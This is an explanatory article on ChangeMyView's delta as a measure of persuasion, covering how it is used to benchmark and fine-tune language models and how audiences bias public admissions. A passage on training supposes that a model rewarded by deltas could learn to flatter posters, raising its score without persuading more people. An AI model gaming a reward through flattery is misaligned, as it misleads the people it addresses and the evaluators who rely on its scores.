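# Public reports of being persuaded as a training and evaluation signal for language models

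## Public reports of persuasion and their use with language models

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply changes a poster's view, wholly or in part, the poster gives it a delta (∆), the mathematical symbol for change. Researchers have counted deltas as evidence of persuasion for about a decade. More recently, some have used the forum to judge how persuasive language models are, and one team has trained a model on comments that received deltas.

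*Change My View On Reddit Helps People Challenge Their Own Opinions* (Malone, 2017) describes a discussion started by Liz Weeks, who had offended her mother by saying that cash was the most useful present she could receive. Weeks wondered whether she was wrong, so she posted her view that cash is an acceptable answer when someone asks an adult what they want for Christmas. She argued that a gift should do the recipient as much good as possible and that money does that best. Many people attacked the premise that a gift should do the most good, which they found cold, but thirty-five pages of discussion did not change her view. Then somebody accepted that premise but argued that cash does not always do the most good, because people do not always know the best thing to buy for themselves. Weeks called this a very good point, explained why, and awarded a delta.

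The delta shows that Weeks publicly credited one particular reply with changing her view. Most arguments leave less evidence than this. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) built a dataset of ChangeMyView discussions that many later studies reuse. They valued deltas because the label comes from a participant in the argument and applies to a single reply, while other records might show only that a view changed at some point in the discussion.

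The delta does not show how far Weeks changed her mind. The winning reply addressed her claim that cash is always the best gift, but her post defended the weaker claim that cash is an acceptable thing to ask for. She could have given up the stronger claim and kept the weaker one. The delta also does not show how long the change lasted or whether she would have reported it to someone outside the forum.

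An attitude is a person's more or less favourable evaluation of something, such as thinking well of cash gifts. Persuasion is a change in someone's attitudes or beliefs caused by a message from somebody else. Nobody can measure an attitude directly. Social scientists call this kind of quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which can be measured directly. Researchers have to measure constructs through indicators, such as deltas. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure.

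*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that they could not verify directly. One check is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Another is whether it also varies with something it should not be measuring. For deltas, the first check is whether people who award them also give different answers when asked privately and act differently afterwards. The second is whether deltas rise and fall with something besides persuasion, such as a poster's wish to look open-minded.

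### Who can see the report

That wish is a case of self-presentation, in which people shape what they say or do to control how others see them. Self-presentation needs an audience, so it makes sense to sort reports of persuasion by who can see them.

A delta is about as public as such a report can be. Anyone can read the thread, and the poster's username appears beside the concession. The Next Web (2019) describes a program that counts the deltas each person earns and lists the totals on a public leaderboard. According to Malone, the forum also has a norm that people whose views have changed should be proud of it and let everybody know.

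A user who tells a chatbot "you convinced me" has a much smaller audience, but the statement still counts as a public report, if only just, because the persuader sees it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three rounds. One participant told the chatbot that its answer "really shifted my imagination" about the Illuminati. The participant also called the exchange extremely helpful in reaching a conclusion about whether the Illuminati is real, but didn't make clear what that conclusion was. Anyone who wants to use such remarks as data has to interpret them. For *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), researchers did this by going through conversation logs. They looked for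 shifts of opinion among people who had talked with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave both sides.

The people in the conspiracy study also reported their belief in the theory to the researchers, rating it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Costello and colleagues passed the first rating to the chatbot along with the participant's reasons, so it was not fully private. Participants gave the second rating after the last round, when the chatbot could no longer reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a similar procedure for political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after talking to a chatbot, and the researchers compared their average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The control group matters because some people change their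 answers when asked the same question twice, even if no one has tried to persuade them.

A confidential rating is hidden from the crowd and the persuader, but not from the researcher. Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect.

Conduct can serve as evidence even when nobody asks for a report. If Weeks had asked for a sweater the following Christmas, her choice would have been some evidence of her view of cash, even if she said nothing about it. A researcher might likewise look at which political forums a person joins after conceding a political argument, or whether they give money to a cause they used to oppose. Conduct can also be ambiguous, since Weeks might ask for a sweater to keep the peace with her mother. It is also easy to confuse with what people say about their conduct. Costello and colleagues asked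 participants how likely they were to unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory. The answers are useful, but they are still private reports of what participants expect to do.

Third-party ratings, in which someone judges how persuasive a text would be for somebody else, do not belong in this ordering because the rater does not report a change of mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a language model as such a rater, prompting it to act as an outside observer of a forum exchange and predict whether a reply won a delta.

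### Unreported changes and false acknowledgements

The same prompt also includes the question of whether the reply changed the poster's view, as if the two questions were the same. Their answers can differ in two ways.

Some people change their minds without saying so. They may be embarrassed, think the shift too small to mention, leave the thread, or change their minds only a week later. The radio host who introduced Malone's piece said that people are not always kind to those who change their views, and gave "flip-flopper" as an example of what they are called. Boing Boing's *Change My View* (2018) quotes Brett Johnson, one of ChangeMyView's highest delta earners at the time, who wrote that in many places people open to changing their minds are scorned for not having held the other view already. He said the forum was the first place he had found where people could change course without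 seeming weak. Johnson is an enthusiast, but if he is right, people admit to changes of mind on the forum that they would keep to themselves elsewhere. Some presumably go unreported there too.

Others say that a reply changed their view when it did not. They may want to thank someone for their effort, end a tiring argument politely, or show the open-mindedness that the forum asks of posters. Such cases are hard to identify from the messages alone, as a discussion reproduced in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) shows. The poster held that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more. One reply argued that unequal pay breeds resentment among colleagues, and the poster gave it a delta and thanked its writer for raising factors they had ignored. Another reply proposed paying all teachers better, and the poster agreed and gave it a delta too. Someone could write both of those messages and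 still think that physics teachers should earn more than English teachers. Perhaps this poster's view did change in part, which is enough for a delta under the forum's rules.

Two probabilities describe these errors separately. The admission rate is the probability that a person whose view changed says so. The false acknowledgement rate is the probability that a person whose view did not change says that it did. An ideal measure would have an admission rate of one and a false acknowledgement rate of zero.

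Researchers who work with deltas acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, but they tend to worry about missed changes. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, caution that deltas may miss partial or unacknowledged shifts, but their list of limitations does not mention deltas awarded without a change of mind. *Change My View?* (2026) holds that the delta almost certainly understates smaller shifts in belief, and therefore treats its findings as conservative about how often persuasion happens. This follows only if unreported changes outnumber false acknowledgements. That assumption may well be correct, but it needs support, because an audience can raise or lower how often both persuaded and unpersuaded people report a change. A community that admires people for changing their minds gives both groups a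 reason to say they have done so. It would collect more deltas than a hostile forum without necessarily measuring persuasion more accurately.

### Three uses with language models

How much any of this matters depends on what someone wants the deltas for.

Public reports of persuasion serve most directly as the outcome of a field test, which is run where people already argue. For *Can AI Change Your View?*, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView and compared their delta rate, the share that won deltas, with that of human commenters. The team argued for a field test because earlier experiments relied on paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them. That criticism is fair, but ChangeMyView posters also know that people are observing them, so the field test replaces one audience with another. Other researchers have continued to use arranged conversations.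 *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against champion debaters and other selected human persuaders in preregistered experiments without a forum audience.

Field tests usually aim to compare persuaders. If posters withhold deltas from all persuaders at the same rate and never award one falsely, every delta rate is too low but the ranking of persuaders is still correct. The ranking can be wrong when one persuader's manner makes conceding easier. For example, a reply that credits the poster with a good point before disagreeing might change no more minds than a blunt one but earn more deltas, because it lets the poster concede without losing face.

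Deltas also help researchers to choose and label texts, often for a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing models. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. For example, one well-known benchmark represents multi-step mathematical reasoning with a set of school word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a persuasion benchmark in which the task is to write a reply to a ChangeMyView post. OpenAI collected persuasive human replies from the forum for comparison, presumably identifying them by their deltas, and human evaluators graded both the human and the model replies. The score is therefore based on third-party ratings, and the forum supplies only the human replies. The main risk to this score is false acknowledgements,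 which would let weak human replies into the comparison set and make the model look more persuasive than it is. Unreported changes of mind would mostly reduce the number of replies to choose from, unless the arguments that persuade people silently differ in kind from those that earn a public concession.

Public reports are a weaker basis for labelling, because a reply that gets no delta may still have persuaded someone. Tan and colleagues matched replies that won a delta with similar replies to the same post that did not. In one pair, the poster wanted drivers to choose their own speed so long as they were not reckless. One reply asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts would assign fault after a crash. The other, which won the delta, described slow and fast drivers meeting on the same road. If the legal objection had also moved the poster a little, it would still have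 gone into the data as a failure. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, face the same problem when they compare the storytelling in comments with and without deltas, because the second group includes any replies that persuaded someone who didn't say so. The problem doesn't affect uses of the archive that don't depend on who changed their mind. For example, *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses the forum's older comments partly because people wrote them before 2016, so they can't have come from a modern language model.

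Public reports of persuasion can also be used to train models. Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its output comes to resemble them. The Zurich team fine-tuned one of its models on comments that had won deltas, using the delta to select what the model learned to imitate. A delta could also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model would write a reply and receive a score (say, one for a delta and zero for none), and the training procedure would then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) investigates reinforcement learning for persuasion, but the listener is a second language model that picks a position on a seven-point scale of agreement, so no person reports being persuaded.

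Bias is more serious in training than in testing because it changes what the model writes, whereas a biased test only misjudges the model. If posters give deltas more readily to replies that praise them, a model trained on those replies will learn to praise as well as argue, whether or not praise changes minds. Reinforcement learning can compound this effect, since each round of training favours whatever earned deltas in the round before. The model's delta rate could then rise without the model persuading more people than it did at the start.

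## How a change of view becomes a delta on ChangeMyView

The delta rate on ChangeMyView depends not only on how persuasive the replies are but also on who posts, which replies they read, whether they admit that their view changed, whether the forum's software records the delta, and whether the discussion still exists when researchers collect it. People and replies drop out at each stage, and some of these losses raise the delta rate while others lower it.

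### Who posts and which replies they read

The forum selects for open-minded posters. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) lists the rules on its wiki at the time. Posters had to "personally hold the view and be open to it changing", explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, and be available to start replying within three hours. The main requirements seem to have lasted. *Venire* (2024), a paper about a tool for moderators, explains that the forum accepts even offensive views if the poster is open to changing their mind, and Nabhani and colleagues (2026) still describe the three-hour limit.

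These rules discourage people who are certain they are right and people who want to announce an opinion and leave. Both groups would award few deltas, so replies probably earn deltas more often on the forum than they would from a random sample of people with the same opinions. Some posters may have partly given up their view before they post. *Change My View?* adds that the forum attracts fluent English speakers who like good-faith debate, and that it has relatively few posts on polarising political topics.

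Even with these posters, persuasion usually fails. Tan and colleagues found that the poster awarded no delta in about 70% of discussions where challengers (the people arguing against the post) had written at least ten replies and the poster had answered at least once. Readers also struggle to predict which posters will award one. When the researchers showed people pairs of posts and asked which writer went on to award a delta, the guesses were no better than chance.

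Posters may not read every reply. Nabhani and colleagues counted an average of about 50 comments from 24 people per post in the same archive. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two to arrive were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Arriving early also helped first-time commenters, so the advantage can't be entirely due to experienced debaters replying first. Presumably some late replies go unread, and others repeat an argument already credited to someone else. A good reply can therefore fail because it came late, which lowers the delta rate.

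A poster is more likely to award at least one delta when more challengers reply, but each extra challenger raises that chance by less than the one before. A popular post can therefore have a high chance of producing a delta but a low delta rate per challenger. Challengers who exchanged a few comments with the poster did better than those who wrote only once, but of those who had replied five times, only about one in 3,000 won a delta.

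According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), moderators remove comments that are rude or hostile or that do not challenge the original post, and they temporarily ban users after a third removal within six months. Presumably few of these comments would have won deltas, so removing them raises the delta rate among those that remain.

### Which changes earn a delta

Under the rules that Musi and colleagues list, anyone who has "acknowledged/hinted" that their view has changed "in some way" should award a delta, so even a small change counts. If a poster hints at a change, other people can point to the rule and ask for a delta, but they can't do this when someone changes their mind and keeps quiet. The rule therefore mostly makes admissions more common among people who have already hinted at a change.

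*Change My View?* distinguishes full reversals, in which posters abandon the original view, from modifications, in which they revise or qualify it, and concessions, in which they grant a good point without fully changing their mind. A delta can leave unclear how a poster's view changed, as in a discussion described in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022). The poster thought that the law should not treat massive companies and local businesses the same. Three replies won deltas; one argued that large and small businesses would be hard to define clearly, another that the law already treats them differently, and a third that the proposed fix would probably harm the people the poster wanted to help.

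The poster may have fully reversed their view and come to want one set of laws for all businesses. They may have modified it, still wanting separate treatment but only where the line is easy to draw. Or they may have granted that the line is hard to draw and still wanted exactly the same law. A dataset that records only whether a comment received a delta does not distinguish these outcomes. *Change My View?* uses such a dataset, with 3,051 posts, and does not count how many deltas reflect each outcome.

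Tan and colleagues report that posters who awarded any deltas awarded 1.5 on average. If a poster reverses a view at most once in a discussion, no more than about two thirds of deltas can each mark a separate reversal. The others mark smaller changes or credit several replies for the same change. The real proportion of reversals is probably well below two thirds, because posters can award deltas for much smaller changes.

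This also makes the false acknowledgement rate depend on what a researcher means by a change. Suppose the poster granted the point about definitions but still wanted the same law. A researcher studying any change in reasoning could count that delta as a true report, while one studying support for the proposal in the title would have to count it as false, even though the poster had followed the forum's rules in good faith. Studies that report "persuasion" on the forum often don't make clear which kind of change they mean.

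### From acknowledgement to dataset

To award a delta, a poster must reply with the symbol and explain how and why their view changed. Some people whose views shifted slightly will not bother, which lowers the delta rate. The requirement may also discourage deltas that people give only to end a conversation, since they would have to invent a reason. Another rule forbids commenters from accusing a poster of being unwilling to change their view. Without that rule, posters who still disagreed might feel more pressure to concede something insincerely.

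DeltaBot, the program that keeps the leaderboard, then confirms the delta and adds it to the commenter's total. In a 2015 letter to the economist Bryan Caplan, one of the forum's moderators called these totals "some internet points" and suggested using the resulting record of thousands of debates for research. Any delta the bot failed to confirm would be missing from the totals, so a delta rate calculated from them would be too low. Tan and colleagues left the forum's first month out of their monthly trends in case the bot was not yet running.

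Other readers can award deltas too, though Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster. Including the rest would raise the number of deltas, but a rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many other readers saw a reply and weren't persuaded.

Account deletion happens last, and its effect is the hardest to predict. Tan and colleagues excluded discussions whose posters had deleted their Reddit accounts by the time of collection. Some posters may have deleted their accounts after conceding an embarrassing argument, which would lower the delta rate, and others after a hostile reception in which they conceded nothing, which would raise it.

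### The corpus and its delta rates

Tan and colleagues assembled an archive of the forum from its opening in January 2013 through August 2015. They used discussions up to early May 2015 for their analysis and kept the last four months for testing, 20,626 discussions in total. After removing threads generated by moderators and the system, Nabhani and colleagues counted 20,436 posts, 1,017,724 comments and 11,643 deltas, or 0.57 deltas per post.

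The 0.57 figure is the number of deltas per post, not the share of posters who changed their minds, since one poster can award several deltas. If posters who awarded any deltas gave an average of 1.5 each, 11,643 deltas would correspond to about 38% of posts. That is still higher than the roughly 30% that Tan and colleagues found in active discussions, where deltas should be more common. Deltas awarded by other readers might account for the gap.

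Published delta rates differ by a factor of thirty, largely because researchers use different denominators. Na and DeDeo collected 100,170 posts with more than 5.8 million replies, and about 1% of the replies had a delta. Their total includes replies to replies, many of which were never attempts to persuade the poster. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, instead counted how often a challenger who debated a poster changed the poster's view. Their figures imply a rate of about 6% among challengers who had all won at least one delta before. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives 10 to 15% as typical for counterarguments. Since even previously successful challengers managed only 6%, that higher figure probably comes from a selected set of replies. How an AI system's delta rate compares with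 "the human rate" therefore depends on which of these rates is used.

### Comparing winning and losing replies

Some posters are easier to persuade than others, so a simple comparison of replies with and without deltas would partly compare posters. The matched pairs that Tan and colleagues built avoid this. For each line of argument that won a delta, they chose the losing one from the same discussion whose opening reply was most similar in wording. If A and B are the sets of words in two opening replies, leaving out very common words such as "the", their similarity is

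|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of words the replies share divided by the number that appear in either. A value of one means that they use the same words, and zero means that they have none in common. The method produced 3,456 pairs for analysis and 807 for testing.

The team also tried to leave out arguments that the poster had never seen. They used only discussions with at least ten challengers, where at least three unsuccessful lines of argument came before the poster's last comment. This seems to have helped, because guessing the winner from the order of the replies was right only 54.3% of the time. Pairing the replies keeps the poster, the topic and the poster's stated reasons constant, but the two commenters can still differ in reputation, and one reply may be easier to concede to than the other.

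Picking the longer of two opening replies identified the winner about 60% of the time. A model using only the word overlap between each reply and the post reached 65.1% accuracy on the test pairs. Winning replies tended to use content words that the poster had not used, perhaps because they brought in new information or a new perspective. They were also calmer and contained more links and more hedges such as "it could be the case". Some of these features are ambiguous. A long reply may contain a better argument, or it may make the poster feel that so much effort deserves a delta. Tan and colleagues suggest that hedges can make an argument easier to accept by softening its tone.

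Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether personal stories persuade. Ta et al., in *An inclusive real world investigation of persuasion in language and verbal behavior*, found that longer, more analytic and less anecdotal messages were more likely to succeed. Na and DeDeo found that arguments from personal experience, causes and examples did well, while comments disputing the relevance of a point did badly. However, they also found that the commenters with the most success overall tended to argue impersonally and concretely. Personal stories may work for commenters who have a relevant one, but no commenter has one for every topic.

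### Concession and empathy

*Change My View?* provides the most suggestive result on self-presentation. A language model labelled replies for ten persuasive strategies, with limited human checking, and the researchers tested how well the labels predicted deltas, accounting for the model's own forecast, made partway through a discussion, of whether the poster would change their mind. Conceding and compromising had the strongest positive association with deltas (a coefficient of +0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Challenging the other person's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16) had negative associations.

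The researchers interpret this as real persuasion. If a challenger grants part of what the poster said, they share more common ground, and the poster has less reason to suspect the challenger's motives. The poster may then consider the evidence more fairly. Attacking the poster's view directly could instead bring up the background beliefs on which the two differ most, so that the same evidence leaves them further apart.

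But the same pattern would appear if friendly replies only made it easier to concede. A poster whose view has shifted a little might give a delta to a friendly challenger but not to someone who made the same argument rudely, which would raise the admission rate. Another might award a delta out of gratitude without having changed their view, which would raise the false acknowledgement rate. Deltas record only the final acknowledgement, so they can't distinguish these effects from persuasion. Distinguishing them would take private ratings of the poster's view before and after friendly and unfriendly replies that make the same arguments.

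The association may also be weaker than it looks. Musi and colleagues searched the paired data from the Tan archive for concessions, in which a reply accepts a point the other person has made and then disagrees, as in "I agree with you that the quality of the movie matters, but…". In their hand-labelled samples they found 262 concessions in winning replies and 314 in losing ones. The difference was statistically significant in only one of three samples, where concessions were less common in the winning replies. They attribute this to the forum's expectation that everyone be charitable, which leads readers to treat these phrases as routine.

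The two studies define concession differently. *Change My View?* includes offers of compromise and attempts to find common ground, which may matter more than a polite "I agree, but". The design may also matter, because the 2018 study compared replies to the same post, while the 2026 study pooled replies to different posts. If agreeable posters attract friendly replies and also award deltas freely, pooling would link friendliness to deltas even if friendliness had no effect. Challengers may also become more conciliatory once a poster shows signs of giving way.

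Musi and colleagues got a different result with comments on Yahoo News articles. Third parties had labelled these comments as persuasive if they contained persuasive language or an intent to persuade. A program that was not very accurate at detecting concessions found them in 49.4% of the persuasive comments it examined and 33% of the others. Concessions may therefore sound persuasive to onlookers without winning more deltas from the people being addressed.

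### Points and reputation

The forum rewards commenters for receiving deltas by displaying each person's total beside their username and keeping its public leaderboard. *Venire* describes deltas as a point system. This system gives commenters a reason to write good arguments, but also to do whatever else makes posters award deltas. Later posters see the totals when deciding how seriously to take a reply.

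In *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024) used seven years of data covering more than a million debates to estimate how reputation affects persuasion. People with many deltas may simply argue better, so the researchers used language models to account for the text of the arguments. They also used differences in how much competition people had faced in earlier debates, which could change someone's delta total for reasons unrelated to their skill. Ten additional reputation points increased the chance of persuasion by 31% relative to the forum's average.

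The results of a randomised experiment were more complicated. With the moderators' consent, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery hid the delta totals of about half of 19,965 challengers between December 2020 and March 2021. The forum's software restored a hidden total whenever its owner won another delta, so they ran a script every minute to hide it again. To posters, these challengers appeared never to have won a delta.

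On average, hiding the totals had no detectable effect on the success rate. But it raised the rate for people with 10 to 39 previous deltas by 1.2 percentage points, or 84%, compared with similar people whose totals remained visible. For people with 40 or more, it lowered the rate by 2.3 points, or 41%. Showing a middling total seems to have been worse than showing no total, perhaps because posters saw it as a sign of mediocrity. Posters also rebutted more of what people with low and middling totals wrote when those totals were visible.

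These subgroup results need some caution because the researchers formed the three groups after seeing how the effect varied across seven narrower ones, and the high-reputation group contained only 229 people. Still, random assignment makes it hard to attribute the differences to skill. The experiment also can't show whether reputation changed posters' minds or only their willingness to award a delta. A poster might reasonably trust someone with a long record of good arguments, but might also find it less embarrassing to concede to that person than to a stranger.

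Skill probably explains part of the top earners' success too. In *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView*, Papakonstantinou and Horne (2023) compared people on the all-time leaderboard with equally active users who persuaded fewer people. The top earners cited more outside evidence, used more moral reasoning, wrote longer and less informal comments, and spent more time going back and forth with others. Their comments were also closer in meaning to what the poster had written. This need not contradict the finding that winning replies use different words from the post, since a reply can address the same idea in new terms.

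Tan and colleagues found that commenters who had tried to change at least sixteen views did not win deltas more often as their totals grew, which they should have if reputation alone produced success. People who made more attempts did have higher success rates, but the lack of improvement suggests that they were better from the start. But experienced commenters may have moved on to harder posts, which could hide any benefit from their growing reputation.

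## How an audience changes what people admit

A poster who awards a delta in public might give a different answer on an unsigned questionnaire. To measure the audience's effect, researchers have to vary only who sees the answer or whether a lie would be caught. Social psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1970s, with conflicting results. In some, reported attitude changes vanished when participants thought a machine could detect their lies. In others, people conformed as much on unsigned forms as on signed ones.

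### Moving to the middle before an argument

People sometimes adjust their stated opinions before anyone has argued with them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviews experiments that warned participants someone would try to change their minds. In the studies it describes from 1973 and 1976 by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, participants shifted towards the middle of the scale when they expected an appeal, then returned to their original positions if the researchers cancelled it.

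Cialdini's group thought the participants were trying to look good. Someone with a moderate opinion seems flexible and broad-minded, and can defend that opinion even to people on the other side. Once the appeal is called off, the participants have nobody to impress. If this is right, they never changed their minds, and only reported a different attitude for a few minutes because it suited the conversation they expected.

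McGuire and Millman offered another explanation in 1965. People who expect to lose an argument may worry about feeling gullible, so they move towards the other side early and can then tell themselves the message had little effect. This explanation doesn't require an audience, since a person can feel gullible alone.

The two explanations make different predictions. People can agree with a speaker in advance only if they know which side the speaker will take, but they can moderate their views knowing only the topic. People who want to look flexible should also shift mainly when they expect to meet the other person. After combining the experiments, Wood and Quinn leaned towards the worry about gullibility. Warnings led participants to agree with the speaker in advance on topics they cared little about, but to defend their existing views on topics with immediate consequences for them. However,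 an earlier review by Johnson and Eagly covered five studies in which people became more moderate when they expected to state their attitudes to others whose positions they did not know. This fits Cialdini's explanation better because there was no known position to agree with.

If Cialdini is right, self-presentation could affect a ChangeMyView discussion before the first reply. Someone who thinks all zoos should close might post that most should, because that sounds more reasonable. Any delta would then record a change from a view the poster did not quite hold. The forum's rule that posters must hold the view they post discourages this, but nobody can check whether they do.

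In *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position*, Druckman and Rozelle (1975) asked people who were about to take part in a debate to choose between compromising their own position and sticking to it at a competitive disadvantage. They were more willing to compromise when they expected an audience to evaluate them than when they expected to debate in private. The obvious interpretation is that the audience made them care more about performing well, which in this debate meant compromising. An audience that admired stubbornness might have had the opposite effect.

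### The bogus pipeline

Participants may keep up appearances for the researcher even when nobody else is watching, which weakens comparisons between public and private answers. To get around this, researchers using the bogus pipeline method show participants a fake machine that supposedly detects their true attitudes, like a lie detector, and then ask about those attitudes. Participants who believe in the machine have little reason to give a flattering answer, because they expect it to expose a false one.

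Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that the procedure reliably changed people's answers, in a way consistent with people caring less about giving socially desirable ones. The effects were larger when researchers asked participants to guess what the machine would show. Roese and Jamieson concluded that the procedure makes answers more truthful. That is probably right, but the evidence is indirect, because researchers can see that the answers become less flattering but have to infer that they become more accurate. Someone guessing a machine's output might also report what they fear it will show instead of what they think.

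People who write an essay against their own view tend to report an attitude closer to the essay afterwards, and several bogus pipeline experiments have tested why. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that contradicting oneself is uncomfortable and that people change their attitude to relieve the discomfort. According to impression management theory, they report an attitude that makes them look consistent, whether or not they hold it. If their attitude has really changed, they should still report the new one when they believe a lie detector is checking their answers.

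Early experiments found that the bogus pipeline reduced the reported change, but supporters of dissonance theory could argue that participants felt the discomfort and blamed it on the intimidating machine, so they had no need to change their attitude. To test this explanation, an experiment had 153 undergraduates write essays against their own views and then report their attitudes on paper, away from the machine. Some of them expected to answer again later on the bogus pipeline, and this expectation alone eliminated the attitude change.

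Students again reported a change when they thought they could safely misreport their attitudes, either because they believed the machine was unreliable or because they expected the researchers to use it only for unrelated questions. The second group also expected to face a working machine, so nervousness about the machine doesn't easily explain why students who expected it to check their attitudes reported no change.

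Another pair of experiments had similar results. In the first, participants reported changed attitudes when they answered on a machine they thought was unreliable, but not on one they thought was reliable. The second varied anonymity and whether the experimenter seemed to be connected with the university. Participants reported a change only when the experimenter seemed to have that connection. The researchers concluded that people fake a change of attitude only if they don't fear exposure and think they may deal with the experimenter again.

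Faking may not be the whole explanation. A person who has just written an essay might be unsure what they now think. If they believe a machine is about to check their answer, the safest answer is the view they have held for years. The bogus pipeline could therefore suppress reports of some real but tentative changes along with false reports. In the terms used for deltas, it could lower the admission rate as well as the false acknowledgement rate.

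### Writing an essay is not like losing an argument

The participants in these experiments responded to something they had written themselves, whereas ChangeMyView posters respond to other people's arguments.

Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, explain what essay writers could gain by misreporting their attitudes. Suppose a student believes that marijuana is harmful but agrees to persuade others to smoke it, which looks bad. The student can't claim to have been forced, because the experimenter stressed that taking part was voluntary, but they can say that marijuana isn't very harmful, which would mean they had done little wrong. This works because the experimenter usually has only a vague idea, if any, of what the student thought before.

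So the student is implying that they held the milder view all along, rather than admitting to a change of mind. A ChangeMyView poster can't do this because their original view is at the top of the thread, so reporting a new attitude reveals the kind of inconsistency that the student's report hides. A wish to look consistent would therefore make students report more change and posters report less. The bogus pipeline experiments are good evidence that people misreport their attitudes to manage impressions, but they don't show whether ChangeMyView has too many deltas or too few.

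The same study also shows that these reports depend on what an audience knows. Schlenker and colleagues ran three experiments in which they paid people to act against their own attitudes. People who received more money reported more attitude change when the circumstances made the money look like a bribe, and less when the circumstances did not. Participants also reported more change when they thought their audience had seen what they did, because people have little to explain to an audience that missed the event.

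There are also doubts about the essay effect itself. In 2024, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* repeated a classic version of the experiment with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after researchers emphasised that they were free to choose, some did so with little choice, and some wrote a neutral essay. Those who wrote against their own view reported different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay, but how much choice they had made no significant difference.

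This result is a problem for dissonance theorists, who expected choice to matter. It is also a problem for Schlenker and colleagues, who argued that people with little choice already have an excuse and don't need to adjust their attitudes. Neither theory seems to predict correctly when people will report a change, even if impression management explains why some of those reports disappear under the bogus pipeline.

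### When anonymity makes little difference

If people report changes of attitude to please an audience, they should do so less on an anonymous form. Forsyth, Riess and Schlenker (1977) tested this in *Impression Management Concerns Governing Reactions to a Faulty Decision* with 212 students. The students spent twenty minutes filling pages of small squares with random digits, a task chosen because people find it boring.

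The experimenter was either friendly or rude, and told the students that she found the task either interesting or boring. She also said she had bet colleagues that most participants would agree with her. Afterwards the students rated the task. Half the groups signed their questionnaires, while the researchers told the others to leave their names off.

Students who met the friendly experimenter tended to agree with her about the task, whether or not they had signed their names. The rude experimenter's opinion had no significant effect. Students who left their names off rated both the task and the experimenter more favourably, by about a fifth of a standard deviation for the task. Forsyth and colleagues suggest that students who had signed held back because warm praise might have looked like flattery.

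This is evidence against the simple view that people give the pleasing answer in public and the honest one in private. But there were only about 26 students in each combination of conditions, too few to rule out a modest effect of anonymity on conformity. The anonymity was also partial. On a 13-point scale, students rated how anonymous they felt at 9.9 without their names and 6.4 with them. And the bet gave students a reason to be kind even if they didn't sign, since an anonymous rating would help the experimenter win just as much as a signed one.

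An audience's opinions can affect how people describe an experience, even if the audience had no part in it. In *Opinion conformity as an impression management tactic* (1977), participants tasted unpleasant liquids and then rated the experience for an interviewer. Women who had been given little justification for taking part rated the task and the experimenter more favourably if the interviewer had made a positive comment. The effect is suggestive, but it appeared in only one subgroup.

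Evidence from other kinds of social influence also suggests that privacy makes less difference than one might expect. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing other people give obviously wrong answers. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, reports that Bond and Smith's 1996 analysis of 97 studies of this kind found no more agreement with the group in public than in private. This does not fit psychologists' usual assumption that participants who agreed were giving in to pressure without believing what they said, because they should then have agreed less in private.

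That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people conform only while others are watching. We learn less from it about admitting a change of mind, because participants in these experiments don't normally defend an answer before they hear the group's. They can repeat the group's wrong answer about a line without having to admit that the group was right and they were wrong.

A 1994 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues comes closer to ordinary argument. It covered experiments in which a minority tried to persuade people who disagreed with it. The minorities influenced public answers about as much as private ones, even though siding with an unpopular group can be embarrassing and so gives people a reason to hide their agreement in public.

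How directly the researchers asked mattered more. A direct measure asks about the issue the minority argued about, so people know their answer could put them on the minority's side. An indirect measure might ask about a loosely related issue, where this is less obvious. Minorities had more influence on indirect measures. For example, someone who hears a vegan argue for a ban on meat might still reject the ban on a confidential form, but become more favourable to stricter rules for slaughterhouses. Wood and colleagues concluded that people resist on direct questions because they themselves know whom they would be agreeing with, even if nobody else does.

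A private survey may miss some of the same changes of mind that deltas miss. A poster who refuses to award a delta because they can't bear to agree with a particular group may also deny the change on a confidential survey. The two measures would then agree even though both had missed the change.

### Private answers are not free of audiences

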